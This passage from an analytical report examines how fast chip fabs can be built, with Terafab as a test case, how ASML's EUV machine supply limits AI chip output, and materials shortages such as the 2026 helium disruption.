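A company can shorten the ramp by copying a process that already works elsewhere. Developing a new process takes much longer. In July TSMC said its next major node, A14, would take five to seven years to go from development through construction to high output. The company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest nodes because the engineers working on them need to collaborate closely with the research teams there.

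### Taiwan, Japan and the United States

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, shows how quickly an overseas project can go. Construction began in April 2022, the fab opened in February 2024, and volume production started that December. TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production at about the same time, though its construction had begun a year earlier. This comparison somewhat overstates Japan's advantage, because the Kumamoto fab uses older and simpler processes for products such as image sensors.

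| Fab | Start of construction | First production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Kumamoto fab | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 months |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Micron, Singapore | January 2026 | Second half of 2028 (planned) | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Micron, New York | January 2026 | About 2030 (planned) | About 4 years |
| TSMC, Texas (proposed) | 2027 | 2031 (planned) | About 4 years |

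Micron's Singapore and New York fabs make a useful comparison because the company started both in the same month. Dataweek's *Micron breaks ground on new wafer fabs* (2026) gives a date for New York more than a year later than the one for Singapore. The projects also differ in product and site, since the Singapore fab will make flash storage inside an existing Micron complex and the New York fab will make DRAM at a new site.

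The physics of construction is the same in every country, so if Exyte's 19 and 38 months describe similar buildings, about half of the American time comes from rules, working practices and organisation. TSMC's record in Arizona supports this. Hartware, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that the first fab there took up to three years to build, and that TSMC has now cut overseas construction from about six quarters to four or five. These figures cannot cover the same work, since three years is twelve quarters. But Hartware attributes the delays to two organisational causes, as TSMC had to learn how to deal with local suppliers and regulators and how to manage projects there. The second fab should start volume production a year earlier than TSMC first planned.

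Some of the best-known delays came from a lack of demand. Work on Samsung's Taylor fab stalled in 2024 and 2025 because it had no committed customers and poor process yields. Samsung changed the planned node from 4 nm to 2 nm, which required redesigning much of the factory. Samsung also stopped building its P5 memory fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, then restarted when AI demand rose. It now aims for full operation there in 2028, although Korean trade press had earlier reported a target of 2029. A buyer who guaranteed years of purchases could have prevented both stoppages, so past building times make fabs look slower to build than they need to be.

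Money does little to shorten delays caused by government rules such as Taiwan's "N-2" policy. The policy requires TSMC to keep 2 nm production on the island until at least 2028, so TSMC cannot make those chips in a US fab before then, even if the building is ready.

### Terafab as a test of speed

Terafab is a good test because its owners have a lot of money and want the chips for themselves. They plan to make logic and memory chips there, and to package and test them. The chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots and SpaceX's planned data centres in space.

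On 20 October 2026 Musk set a target of volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, but called the dates "very aggressive" and said they had "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects a much later date. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026) gives its schedule for the first phase as 20 months to build, 17 to equip and 6 to ramp. Counted from September 2026, the stages end as follows:

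| Stage | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Approximate end |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 20 months | Mid-2028 |
| Equipping | 17 months | Late 2029 |
| Ramp to volume | 6 months | Mid-2030 |

SemiAnalysis assumes that construction takes 20 months, which is close to Exyte's figure for Taiwan and about half the figure for the United States. Its six-month ramp is also shorter than Wei's one to two years, though SemiAnalysis may mean the time to the first large output and Wei the time to full output. If Terafab began operating in late 2029 and the ramp took as long as Wei expects, it would reach full output between late 2030 and late 2031.

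Musk's target for Terafab leaves 22 to 27 months from the start of foundation work. If the building alone takes 20 months, two to seven remain for installing tools and starting production. TSMC plans 9 to 11 months for those steps with a process it already knows. Terafab can meet the date only if workers install tools in finished areas while others are still building the rest, and if almost nothing goes wrong.

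Musk's companies are overlapping the stages where they can. In November their buyers visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have agreed to speed up deliveries. The first EUV machine, which costs about $400 million, should arrive in mid-2027 and may sit idle for months until a building is ready. A normal chipmaker would try to avoid paying for an idle machine, but for Terafab this is a cheap way to remove one possible delay.

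The manufacturing process may also limit how soon production can start. Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process, which Intel does not expect to use for high-volume production until the second half of 2028. To meet Musk's target, a new team in a new building would have to reach high volume at the same time as Intel, which invented the process. Terafab is also discussing Intel's 2 nm process, which could reduce this risk. It has not named a partner or a process for memory, which makes up the larger part of its planned output.

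#### The research fab

The research fab that Tesla is building near Austin will provide an earlier check. Tesla broke ground in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects construction to take 15 months and tool installation another six, so the first experimental wafers would come at about the beginning of 2028. Musk expects a working test chip in May or June 2027, before SemiAnalysis expects the building to be finished.

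The tools for that chip would have to be running by about early spring to leave time for processing. The chip is a block of SRAM, a simple, regular memory that engineers often use to test a new process. If Tesla makes it in Austin by June, SemiAnalysis's schedule for the research fab will have been at least half a year too slow, and its forecast for the main fab will look doubtful too. Missing the date would be weaker evidence in favor of SemiAnalysis's schedule, because Musk's targets leave no room for ordinary problems.

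#### Progress by December 2026

Construction is under way. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that Dodge Construction Network listed the first phase as the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October. Photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), published on 30 November, show new buildings rising on the site. Neither source suggests that the target date has changed.

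It is unclear whether TSMC will take part. Wei has confirmed talks about using its capacity, but insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it was involved in. Musk says "we" will build and operate Terafab, though TSMC might rent part of it. An agreement could give the project some of the experience it lacks.

#### What the money would buy

The first phase of Terafab has a budget of $16.8 billion. TrendForce's *Tesla's Terafab Takes Shape in Texas with $16.8B First Phase* (2026) reports that in May SpaceX had given the county a figure of $55 billion, rising to as much as $119 billion with later expansion. The complex may have up to four phases, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, and the widely repeated floor area of 100 million square feet covers all of them.

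Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm production line that starts 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month. If we take Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic per gigawatt as a rough guide, that is enough for two to three gigawatts of AI chips a year, or less if some of the money goes to memory and packaging. Musk hopes to bring 10 gigawatts of computing online in 2027 with chips from other companies, so his companies will still need outside suppliers even if the first phase opens on time.

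Terafab's long-term aim is to make one terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of AI chips a year. The research firm Bernstein estimated that this would cost $5 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. Its analysts divided one terawatt by the power that a rack of Nvidia chips draws, then used the number of chips per rack, die sizes and yields to estimate that the project would need about 25 million logic wafers and 16 million memory wafers a year. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million wafers in 2025, including those made with old technologies.

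Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* reports Bernstein's estimate that the project would need 142 to 358 fabs. Bernstein assumes each fab costs $35 billion, so the total would be about $5 trillion for the lower number and $12.5 trillion for the upper. Tom's Hardware criticises the assumption that every fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, which it considers too high for advanced logic and too low for DRAM. Using its own figures, it estimates that about 105 logic fabs would cost $3.15 trillion, and that the total would be over $4 trillion including memory and packaging.

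The number of wafers is at least as uncertain. Patel's estimates for Nvidia's Rubin chips imply 55 million 3 nm wafers per terawatt, about twice Bernstein's figure, and 170 million memory wafers, about ten times Bernstein's. Bernstein based its count partly on a later Nvidia system, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The true cost could therefore be well above $5 trillion.

Terafab's own plans are smaller. Its representatives have told equipment makers that they want to make a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. By Patel's figures, memory would limit output to roughly 50 gigawatts of chips a year, while by Bernstein's, logic would limit it to roughly 140. That is 5% to 14% of a terawatt.

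### Which months money can remove

Wei is well placed to judge building times. TSMC has more experience than anyone else, and it still expects supply to stay tight in 2027 despite raising its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. But he also had a reason to stress the difficulty, because he was answering a question about a customer that wants to make its own chips. Kumamoto went from bare ground to volume production in 32 months, slightly less than the three years his shortest estimates add up to. However, volume production starts before the ramp is complete, and Kumamoto's processes are simpler than those for AI chips. The evidence suggests that fabs have a minimum building time and that most projects exceed it.

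The table compares slow projects with the fastest ones. The savings are rough, because the projects differ in size and purpose.

| Stage | What money can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | One to two years, with a prepared site and early agreements on water, power and tax | A few months |
| Foundations, shell and cleanroom | About 19 months in the United States, with more workers and round-the-clock shifts | 19 to 20 months |
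| Tools | Perhaps a year, with early orders, spare tools and larger installation crews | 9 to 11 months for a known process |
| Ramp to full output | Some months, by licensing a working process | One to two years |

Building and equipping a fab at the fastest pace takes 28 to 31 months. If the two stages overlap, volume production could plausibly start within about two years of the first foundations, but full output would take at least another year. Terafab's target therefore seems barely possible for a team that has never built a fab. SemiAnalysis's date is more believable, although a date between the two would not be surprising.

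#### Empty shells

Having a building ready before it is needed saves the most time. A company with a finished shell can skip the first two stages and, judging by TSMC's second Arizona fab, could begin volume production in about a year. Companies can also reuse old fabs. TSMC is closing two that use small wafers and will use the space to support advanced production.

In TSMC's plan for Brazos County, the building accounts for $8.6 billion of the $22.6 billion total cost, and tools and equipment, including the cleanroom systems, account for the rest. If capital costs 10% a year, keeping the building empty for a year costs about $0.9 billion. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each has revenue of $4.8 billion a year. Only part of that is profit, but if demand is strong, a company can afford to leave the building empty for quite a while as it waits for tools.

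A chipmaker that puts up a building before it is needed risks weak demand, and the building may also turn out to be unsuitable for the next process, as happened to Samsung in Taylor. A buyer with unlimited money could pay for the empty buildings and accept that some would need rebuilding. But the buyer would have to start early, because buildings ordered in December 2026 would add little cleanroom space before the second half of 2028.

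#### Many sites at once

Building fabs at several sites at once adds more capacity when they open, but it does not shorten the time each one takes to build. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs in progress worldwide, 13 of them leading-edge or packaging fabs in Taiwan. Companies across the industry will start building 20 new fabs or production lines for 300 mm wafers in 2026 and another 18 in 2027, according to figures from the trade association SEMI in SMM's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029*. SEMI expects construction spending to rise by 23% in 2026 and 33% in 2027.

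Builders can pour foundations at all these sites in the same month if they can find enough workers. Equipping all the sites at once is harder, because they order tools from the same few manufacturers. Musk's companies can pay to move Terafab up the queue, but unless the toolmakers produce more, another fab will get its machines later.

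## The supply of EUV lithography machines

By July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all the EUV machines it could make through the end of 2027, according to CNA's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*. Fabs need these machines to make advanced logic and the newest memory. Patel forecasts that they will become the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. His forecast depends on how many machines ASML can build and how many are needed for each gigawatt of chips.

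### How the machine works

An EUV machine consists of a light source, a series of mirrors, and two moving platforms called stages, one for the mask and one for the wafer.

Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, designs the light source. The source releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a carbon dioxide laser from the German company Trumpf hits each droplet in flight with two or three pulses. The first pulse spreads the droplet out, and the last turns it into a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that gives off extreme ultraviolet light.

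Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors by depositing many extremely thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce each other only if every layer has the right thickness. Even a good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. This loss makes the power of the source important, because each exposure needs a certain dose of light and a weaker beam takes longer to deliver it.

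The mask is also a mirror. It reflects the pattern into the remaining optics, which shrink it and project it onto the wafer. During an exposure the two stages move in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts to the next area, and the machine repeats this dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. Successive layers still have to line up to within about 3 nm. The errors of the individual parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to within 1 nm.

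### Why production grows slowly

A current EUV machine weighs about 180 tons and has roughly 100,000 parts, according to *Terafab: One Terawatt of Compute Per Year* by fernandovd, a newsletter author who worked on EUV at ASML. Highly trained staff assemble it mostly by hand. After testing it in the Netherlands, they take it apart, fly it to the customer in several planes, rebuild it and test it again, which takes many months.

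The minimum rule also applies to the machine's parts, so ASML can double its output only if it gets twice as many of each. Mirrors are probably the hardest part to make in larger numbers. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be under a millimetre. Specialists who have trained at Zeiss for years finish the surfaces by hand. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work and that each machine needs about 18 mirrors. On that estimate, 65 machines a year need about 1,200 mirrors and 110 machines need about 2,000. Making this many mirrors is enough to strain a small group of specialists, and the volume is too low to justify the kind of automation that makes mass production cheap.

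The other suppliers have similar problems. Trumpf would have to make twice as many lasers, Cymer twice as many light sources, and the Dutch company VDL twice as many precision modules. Fernandovd says all of them are already working at full capacity. ASML bought another supplier, Berliner Glas, in 2020, which Fernandovd takes as a sign that supply was already tight. ASML depends on more than 10,000 companies, including its suppliers' suppliers.

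Caution also limited expansion. In March 2026 Patel argued that ASML and its suppliers had not tried to expand on a massive scale because they did not believe anyone would want 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Fernandovd remembers ASML using every means it had to raise output. Both accounts could be true, since a company can push its existing production lines hard and still hesitate to build new ones. In January 2026 ASML announced plans to cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly in the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026). The cuts may have spared production staff, but a company preparing for the fastest possible growth would probably not have made them.

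#### The new site in Eindhoven

ASML is building a second large production site, near Eindhoven Airport. It started planning the site three years before construction began in September 2026, according to Omroep Brabant's *Bouw nieuwe ASML-campus feestelijk van start*. It expects to complete the first phase in 2029, about six years after planning started.

IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026) describes the legal and practical obstacles to the company's expansion. The province granted a permit for nitrogen emissions only in March 2026, on condition that ASML improve woodland elsewhere. Three of nine landowners refused the city's offer and face expropriation. Opponents filed four objections with the country's highest administrative court, and the grid operator has to extend a high-voltage station. The Dutch government is spending €2.5 billion on infrastructure,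 housing and the power grid to support the expansion, so the project has not lacked money or political backing.

The first staff may move into ASML's new site by early 2028. Its first phase will have room for at least 3,000 people, but most will come from ASML's existing sites, Xinhua reports. The first phase will therefore add floor space and a more efficient assembly layout before it adds many workers. ASML will have to build most of the extra machines it plans for 2027 and 2028 in its existing buildings.

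### How many gigawatts a machine can support

Patel calculated a ceiling on AI chip production from the number of EUV exposures the chips need, where one exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through the machine. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic with 20 exposures each, or 1.1 million exposures. Another 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million. If each 5 nm wafer needs about 15 exposures, each memory wafer needs nearly five, and memory accounts for about 40% of the total.

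An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 exposures a year. At that rate, making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half machines. Patel expected the world to have some 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips.

As a formula:

$$G = \frac{N \times s \times 8{,}760 \times h \times u}{E}$$

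Here $G$ is the output in gigawatts of AI chips a year, $N$ the number of machines, $s$ the share of their time that goes to AI chips, $h$ the wafers exposed per hour, $u$ the fraction of time the machine is running, and $E$ the exposures needed per gigawatt. There are 8,760 hours in a year. $E$ is the sum over the three kinds of wafer:

$$E = 55{,}000\,e_{3} + 6{,}000\,e_{5} + 170{,}000\,e_{m}$$

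where $e_3$, $e_5$ and $e_m$ are the exposures per wafer of 3 nm logic, 5 nm logic and memory. With Patel's figures and no rounding, the result is 207 gigawatts. The next table changes the assumptions, always with 700 machines.

| Assumption changed | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| AI gets half of the machines' time | 103 |
| AI gets a quarter | 52 |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 276 |
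| 25 exposures per 3 nm wafer instead of 20 | 182 |
| 15 exposures per 3 nm wafer | 240 |
| Fernandovd's throughput | 573 |
| Fernandovd's exposures per gigawatt | 591 |
| Both of fernandovd's figures | 1,638 |

Output is proportional to AI's share of the machines' time and to the machines' speed. The number of exposures per 3 nm wafer matters less, because those wafers account for only 55% of all exposures. With a quarter of the machines' time, AI would get 52 gigawatts of chips a year, the amount that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants for OpenAI alone by 2030.

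The last three rows show how uncertain the ceiling is. Fernandovd's similar calculation for a terawatt of chips gave about 430 machines, or 0.43 per gigawatt, an eighth of Patel's figure. The gap has two causes of roughly equal size.

#### Exposures per hour

Fernandovd uses the published speed of ASML's current model, 220 wafers an hour, and assumes it runs 85% of the time. That gives 1.64 million exposures a year per machine, 2.8 times as many as Patel's 590,000. But that speed assumes a fairly low dose of light. Layers that need a higher dose take longer, and many installed machines are older, slower models.

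Past production provides a rough check on the two speeds. Epoch AI estimates that fabs completed 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes in the year to August 2025. At 15 to 20 exposures each, those wafers needed 48 to 70 million exposures. The roughly 300 EUV machines then in use could have done almost 500 million at the published speed, or about 180 million at Patel's. Memory, other logic nodes and development work used some of the remaining capacity, but they can't have used the more than 400 million exposures left over at the published speed. At five exposures per wafer, that would have taken more than 80 million memory wafers, over five times the number of wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped that year.

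So the fleet's average output was probably no higher than Patel's figure and may have been lower. The machines may still have been capable of more. Packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, and a fab with spare EUV time has little reason to increase its machines' output. If EUV became the bottleneck, engineers would look for ways to get more wafers through the machines.

#### Exposures per gigawatt

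The second cause is the number of wafers. Fernandovd estimates that a terawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips needs about 700 million exposures, or 0.7 million per gigawatt, while Patel estimates 2 million per gigawatt for Rubin. Fernandovd counts about 25 finished GPU packages per logic wafer. SemiAnalysis's calculation for smartphone wafers implies only six or seven Rubins per 3 nm wafer, perhaps because it includes the CPUs and network chips that go with them. The two estimates also differ in how much memory they include. Without a breakdown from Nvidia, it is hard to say which is more accurate.

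An error of this size has a limited effect on when EUV becomes the bottleneck. Suppose that AI gets half of all EUV time and that AI chip production doubles every year from 20 gigawatts in 2026, the amount Patel expects American data centres to add. With Patel's figures and ASML's current plans, demand exceeds the ceiling in 2028. If this estimate of the ceiling is 50% too low, that happens in 2029, and if each machine can support eight times as many gigawatts, it happens around 2032.

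Newer chips also do more computing per gigawatt, so total computing can keep growing after the number of gigawatts stops growing.

Patel estimates that three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the roughly $50 billion cost of the data centre they supply. The machines also last a decade or more and can make another gigawatt of chips every year.

### What ASML has planned since March

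In March, Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. ASML has since raised its production plans twice and is considering a third increase.

ASML shipped 44 or 48 EUV machines in 2025. The higher figure may include the first High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns, while the lower covers only standard "low-NA" machines. In April 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company should ship 60 low-NA machines that year and would be able to ship 80 in 2027, according to RTÉ (2026). In July ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned a 30% increase for 2027, and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

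The figure of 65 machines is still a plan. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At least one delivery due in late 2026 has slipped to early 2027, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. ASML's high sales forecast for the fourth quarter suggests that many deliveries will come at the end of the year. The final count will probably be in the low or mid 60s.

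The next table adds the planned machines to the roughly 330 installed by the end of 2025. It assumes that output stays at 110 a year after 2028 and that no machines are retired. Since installation takes months, each year's fleet limits chip production in the following year.

| Year | Machines shipped | Fleet at year's end | Ceiling for the next year, all for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44–48 | 330 | 98 GW |
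| 2026 | 65 | 395 | 117 GW |
| 2027 | 85 | 480 | 142 GW |
| 2028 | 110 | 590 | 174 GW |
| 2029 | 110 | 700 | 207 GW |
| 2030 | 110 | 810 | 239 GW |

If ASML succeeds, its output in 2028 will match what Patel expected around 2030, and the fleet will reach 700 machines about a year sooner. If output kept growing by 30% a year after 2028, there would be about 920 machines at the end of 2030. Patel was therefore somewhat too pessimistic about ASML's willingness to expand, but even 920 machines would raise the ceiling only modestly, to about 270 gigawatts.

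Demand for EUV machines has risen faster than ASML planned for, and in October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short. ASML is now looking for ways to add more supply, "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers want to order machines for 2029 and even 2030. ASML has not published a new target.

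This supports Patel's forecast, but the order book can be full even when EUV machines are not limiting chip production, because chipmakers order machines for fabs they have yet to finish and may ask for more than they need in a shortage. Until late 2027, a lack of cleanroom space probably limits output more than a lack of EUV machines. From 2028, when many of the fabs now under construction open, the machines could easily become the tighter constraint.

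### Faster machines and upgrades

Patel deliberately left improvements in machine speed out of the calculation. ASML will start selling a faster model, the NXE:3800F, in early 2027. It is rated at 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current version's 230. If all 85 machines planned for 2027 were the new model, the extra speed would add as much capacity as about 11 more machines of the current version.

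Upgrades to machines already in fabs could add more capacity, and sooner, because so many machines are installed. ASML does not publish how much capacity its upgrades add, but if they made a fleet of 395 machines 10% faster, the gain would equal about 40 new machines, twice the increase in shipments that ASML plans for 2027. Upgrades also need no extra cleanroom space. Dassen told investors that upgrades and faster models together would bring "a significant enhancement to our customers' capacity" (CNA, 2026).

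Chipmakers are buying upgrades for their existing machines. ASML's sales of services and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, about €400 million above its forecast. Tom's Hardware attributes this largely to strong demand for upgrades.

Larger gains depend on the light source. ASML hopes to raise the source's power from about 500 to 1,000 watts, and fernandovd expects this to raise speeds to around 330 wafers an hour by 2030, 43% more than the current model. If half of a fleet of 700 machines gained that much, and real output rose in proportion, the ceiling would rise from 207 to about 250 gigawatts, roughly what 150 additional machines would add. More light helps most on layers that need a high dose, because on other layers the movement of the stages starts to limit the speed.

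### Older nodes

Chipmakers can also avoid EUV by making AI processors on the 7 nm node, which needs only DUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, put this idea to Dylan Patel in the March interview. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, does 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The B100, on a newer node, does a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain came from design improvements that engineers could also apply to 7 nm chips, so old fabs might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

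Dylan Patel replied that arithmetic speed is a poor measure, because large AI models run on many chips at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek split one of its models across 160 GPUs. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A 7 nm chip holds fewer transistors than a more advanced one, so the same model needs more chips, and more of its data has to move over the slower connections between them. In one comparison, Blackwell performed about 20 times as well as Hopper when running DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 tokens a second, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

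The example supports only part of the argument. Hopper and Blackwell both use the 5 nm family of nodes, so the twentyfold gain came from networking, packaging and design, not from smaller transistors. Patel accepts that a new 7 nm chip could have some of those improvements too, but says that others are impossible on 7 nm. Designers can also put more dies in each package, as Huawei did when it went from one die to two in its Ascend chips. But designers working on 3 nm can do the same and keep their advantage.

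The lack of spare 7 nm capacity is a bigger problem for the proposal. The host assumed that total 7 nm capacity was similar to 3 nm capacity, about 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would give only 33 gigawatts even if 7 nm chips were as good as Rubin and every current customer gave up its wafers. Reaching 50 to 100 gigawatts would require new fabs with new DUV machines, which are also scarce. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, in 2026. It plans to increase output by the same percentages as for EUV, but Dassen does not expect that to satisfy demand either.

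Moving logic to older nodes would not eliminate the need for EUV, because the newest memory uses it too. By Patel's figures, moving all logic to 7 nm would free about 60% of EUV exposures. He thinks chipmakers might do this despite the higher costs and power use if computing became scarce enough. The main users of this approach are currently Chinese firms, which cannot buy EUV machines.

### High-NA machines

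NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. A wider cone lets the machine print finer patterns. A High-NA machine may need only one exposure for a very fine layer that requires two or more on a standard EUV machine.

High-NA EUV machines are close to regular use. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel has exposed more than a million wafers with them and plans to use them for its 14A process in 2028. Samsung plans to use them for DRAM production that same year and for logic later. ASML says the installed machines are available for work nearly 90% of the time. Samsung and TSMC committed to the technology in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). But TSMC will not start using it until 2030 or 2031.

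High-NA machines will probably do little to relieve the shortage before then. ASML makes them too, with mirrors from Zeiss, so producing more of them is likely to take people and parts from the standard model. They also print only half as large an area per exposure, about 430 mm². A large AI die covers around 800 mm², so designers have to split it or join two exposures, which reduces the gain.

The largest known request comes from Terafab. It has told ASML that it may need up to 100 High-NA machines by 2030, according to DonanımHaber, citing The Information. At about $400 million each, 100 machines would cost about $40 billion, or about 80% of ASML's expected 2026 sales. ASML has left most of this potential demand out of its forecasts, so any order would add to demand it already cannot meet.

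An order of a hundred High-NA machines roughly fits Terafab's plans. By Patel's figures, Terafab's long-term target of a million wafers a month would require about 190 standard machines. A hundred High-NA machines could do the same work if each High-NA exposure replaced about two standard ones. The delivery date is much less plausible. Even if ASML spread the order from 2028 to 2030, it would have to supply about 33 machines a year to one customer, and it currently sells High-NA machines one or two at a time.

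### Free-electron lasers and X-rays

Two other technologies would change the light. One is a free-electron laser, which sends electrons at nearly the speed of light past rows of magnets, making them wiggle and give off an intense beam. It could replace the tin droplets and supply several EUV machines at once. The American startup xLight is developing one. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced plans to invest up to $150 million in the company, which was aiming for a prototype by 2028.

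With such a laser, production of Cymer's and Trumpf's parts would not have to increase, and more power would let each machine expose more wafers. But chipmakers would still need ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors, and the mirrors would have to withstand the stronger beam. The laser would also have to outperform ASML's own source, which should be twice as powerful by 2030.

X-ray lithography could replace the whole EUV machine. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can in principle print fine patterns without multiple exposures. Another American startup, Substrate, announced $100 million in funding for this approach in October 2025. It said it had printed patterns as fine as those from High-NA EUV machines and wanted to produce chips by 2028. Besides printing fine patterns, a production machine has to align dozens of layers, expose wafers quickly and run for months with few defects.

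EUV took about 12 years to go from the first full-field test chips to mass production. An ASML demonstration machine produced those chips in 2008, according to fernandovd, and Patel dates mass production to around 2020. At the same pace, a technology that reached the 2008 stage in 2025 would be ready for mass production in 2037, and at twice the pace in 2031. China's EUV prototype has the same development ahead of it, though its engineers already know that the method works.

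## Materials, gases and other small inputs

Even a fab with all its EUV machines needs a constant supply of wafers, gases and chemicals. Raw materials account for only about 5% of the value added in the semiconductor supply chain, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. Yet making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The trade association SEMI considers 500 a minimum, according to the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical makers.

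With a list this long, trouble with at least one item is likely. Suppose that each of 500 chemicals had a one-in-a-thousand chance of running short in a given year, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that at least one ran short would be

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

or about two years in every five. Most of these shortages would never stop a fab, because fabs keep stocks and often have a second supplier.

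A fab without a second supplier cannot find one quickly, because its materials have to be extremely pure. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the supply chain, says that one contaminated batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern from the mask, can ruin wafers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimates that a leading-edge fab may need two to three years of testing to change its photoresist supplier. Some changes may be faster, but test wafers spend months in the fab, so four rounds of testing can easily take a year. New suppliers therefore wait a long time for their first large order, and few companies try to enter the market. The Japanese firms JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are the main photoresist makers, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply much of the high-purity gas.

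Materials, gases and other small inputs are cheap enough that chipmakers can pay almost any price for them, but paying more helps quickly only if another supplier already makes the material at the necessary quality.

### Shortages that higher bids can relieve

#### Helium

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and to carry reactive chemicals when they deposit films, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. At the start of March 2026, Iranian strikes halted production at Ras Laffan, where Qatar has its helium plants, and the war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Helium prices rose by between 40% and 100%.

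The largest chipmaking countries depended heavily on Qatar. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea had bought about 65% of its helium there. The consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and revalidate suppliers, which could take months (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*). The closure also stranded about 200 specialised helium containers. In late March, Tom's Hardware expected the loss to affect fabs within weeks.

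The large chipmakers appear to have avoided any serious disruption. In April TSMC said it had safety stocks and suppliers in several regions and expected no near-term effect on its operations (ARY News, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). SK Hynix had made a similar statement in March. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and China had temporarily banned exports (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

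Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing in November. The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace she had not heard of any company closing a plant. The clearest sign of strain was a report from Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

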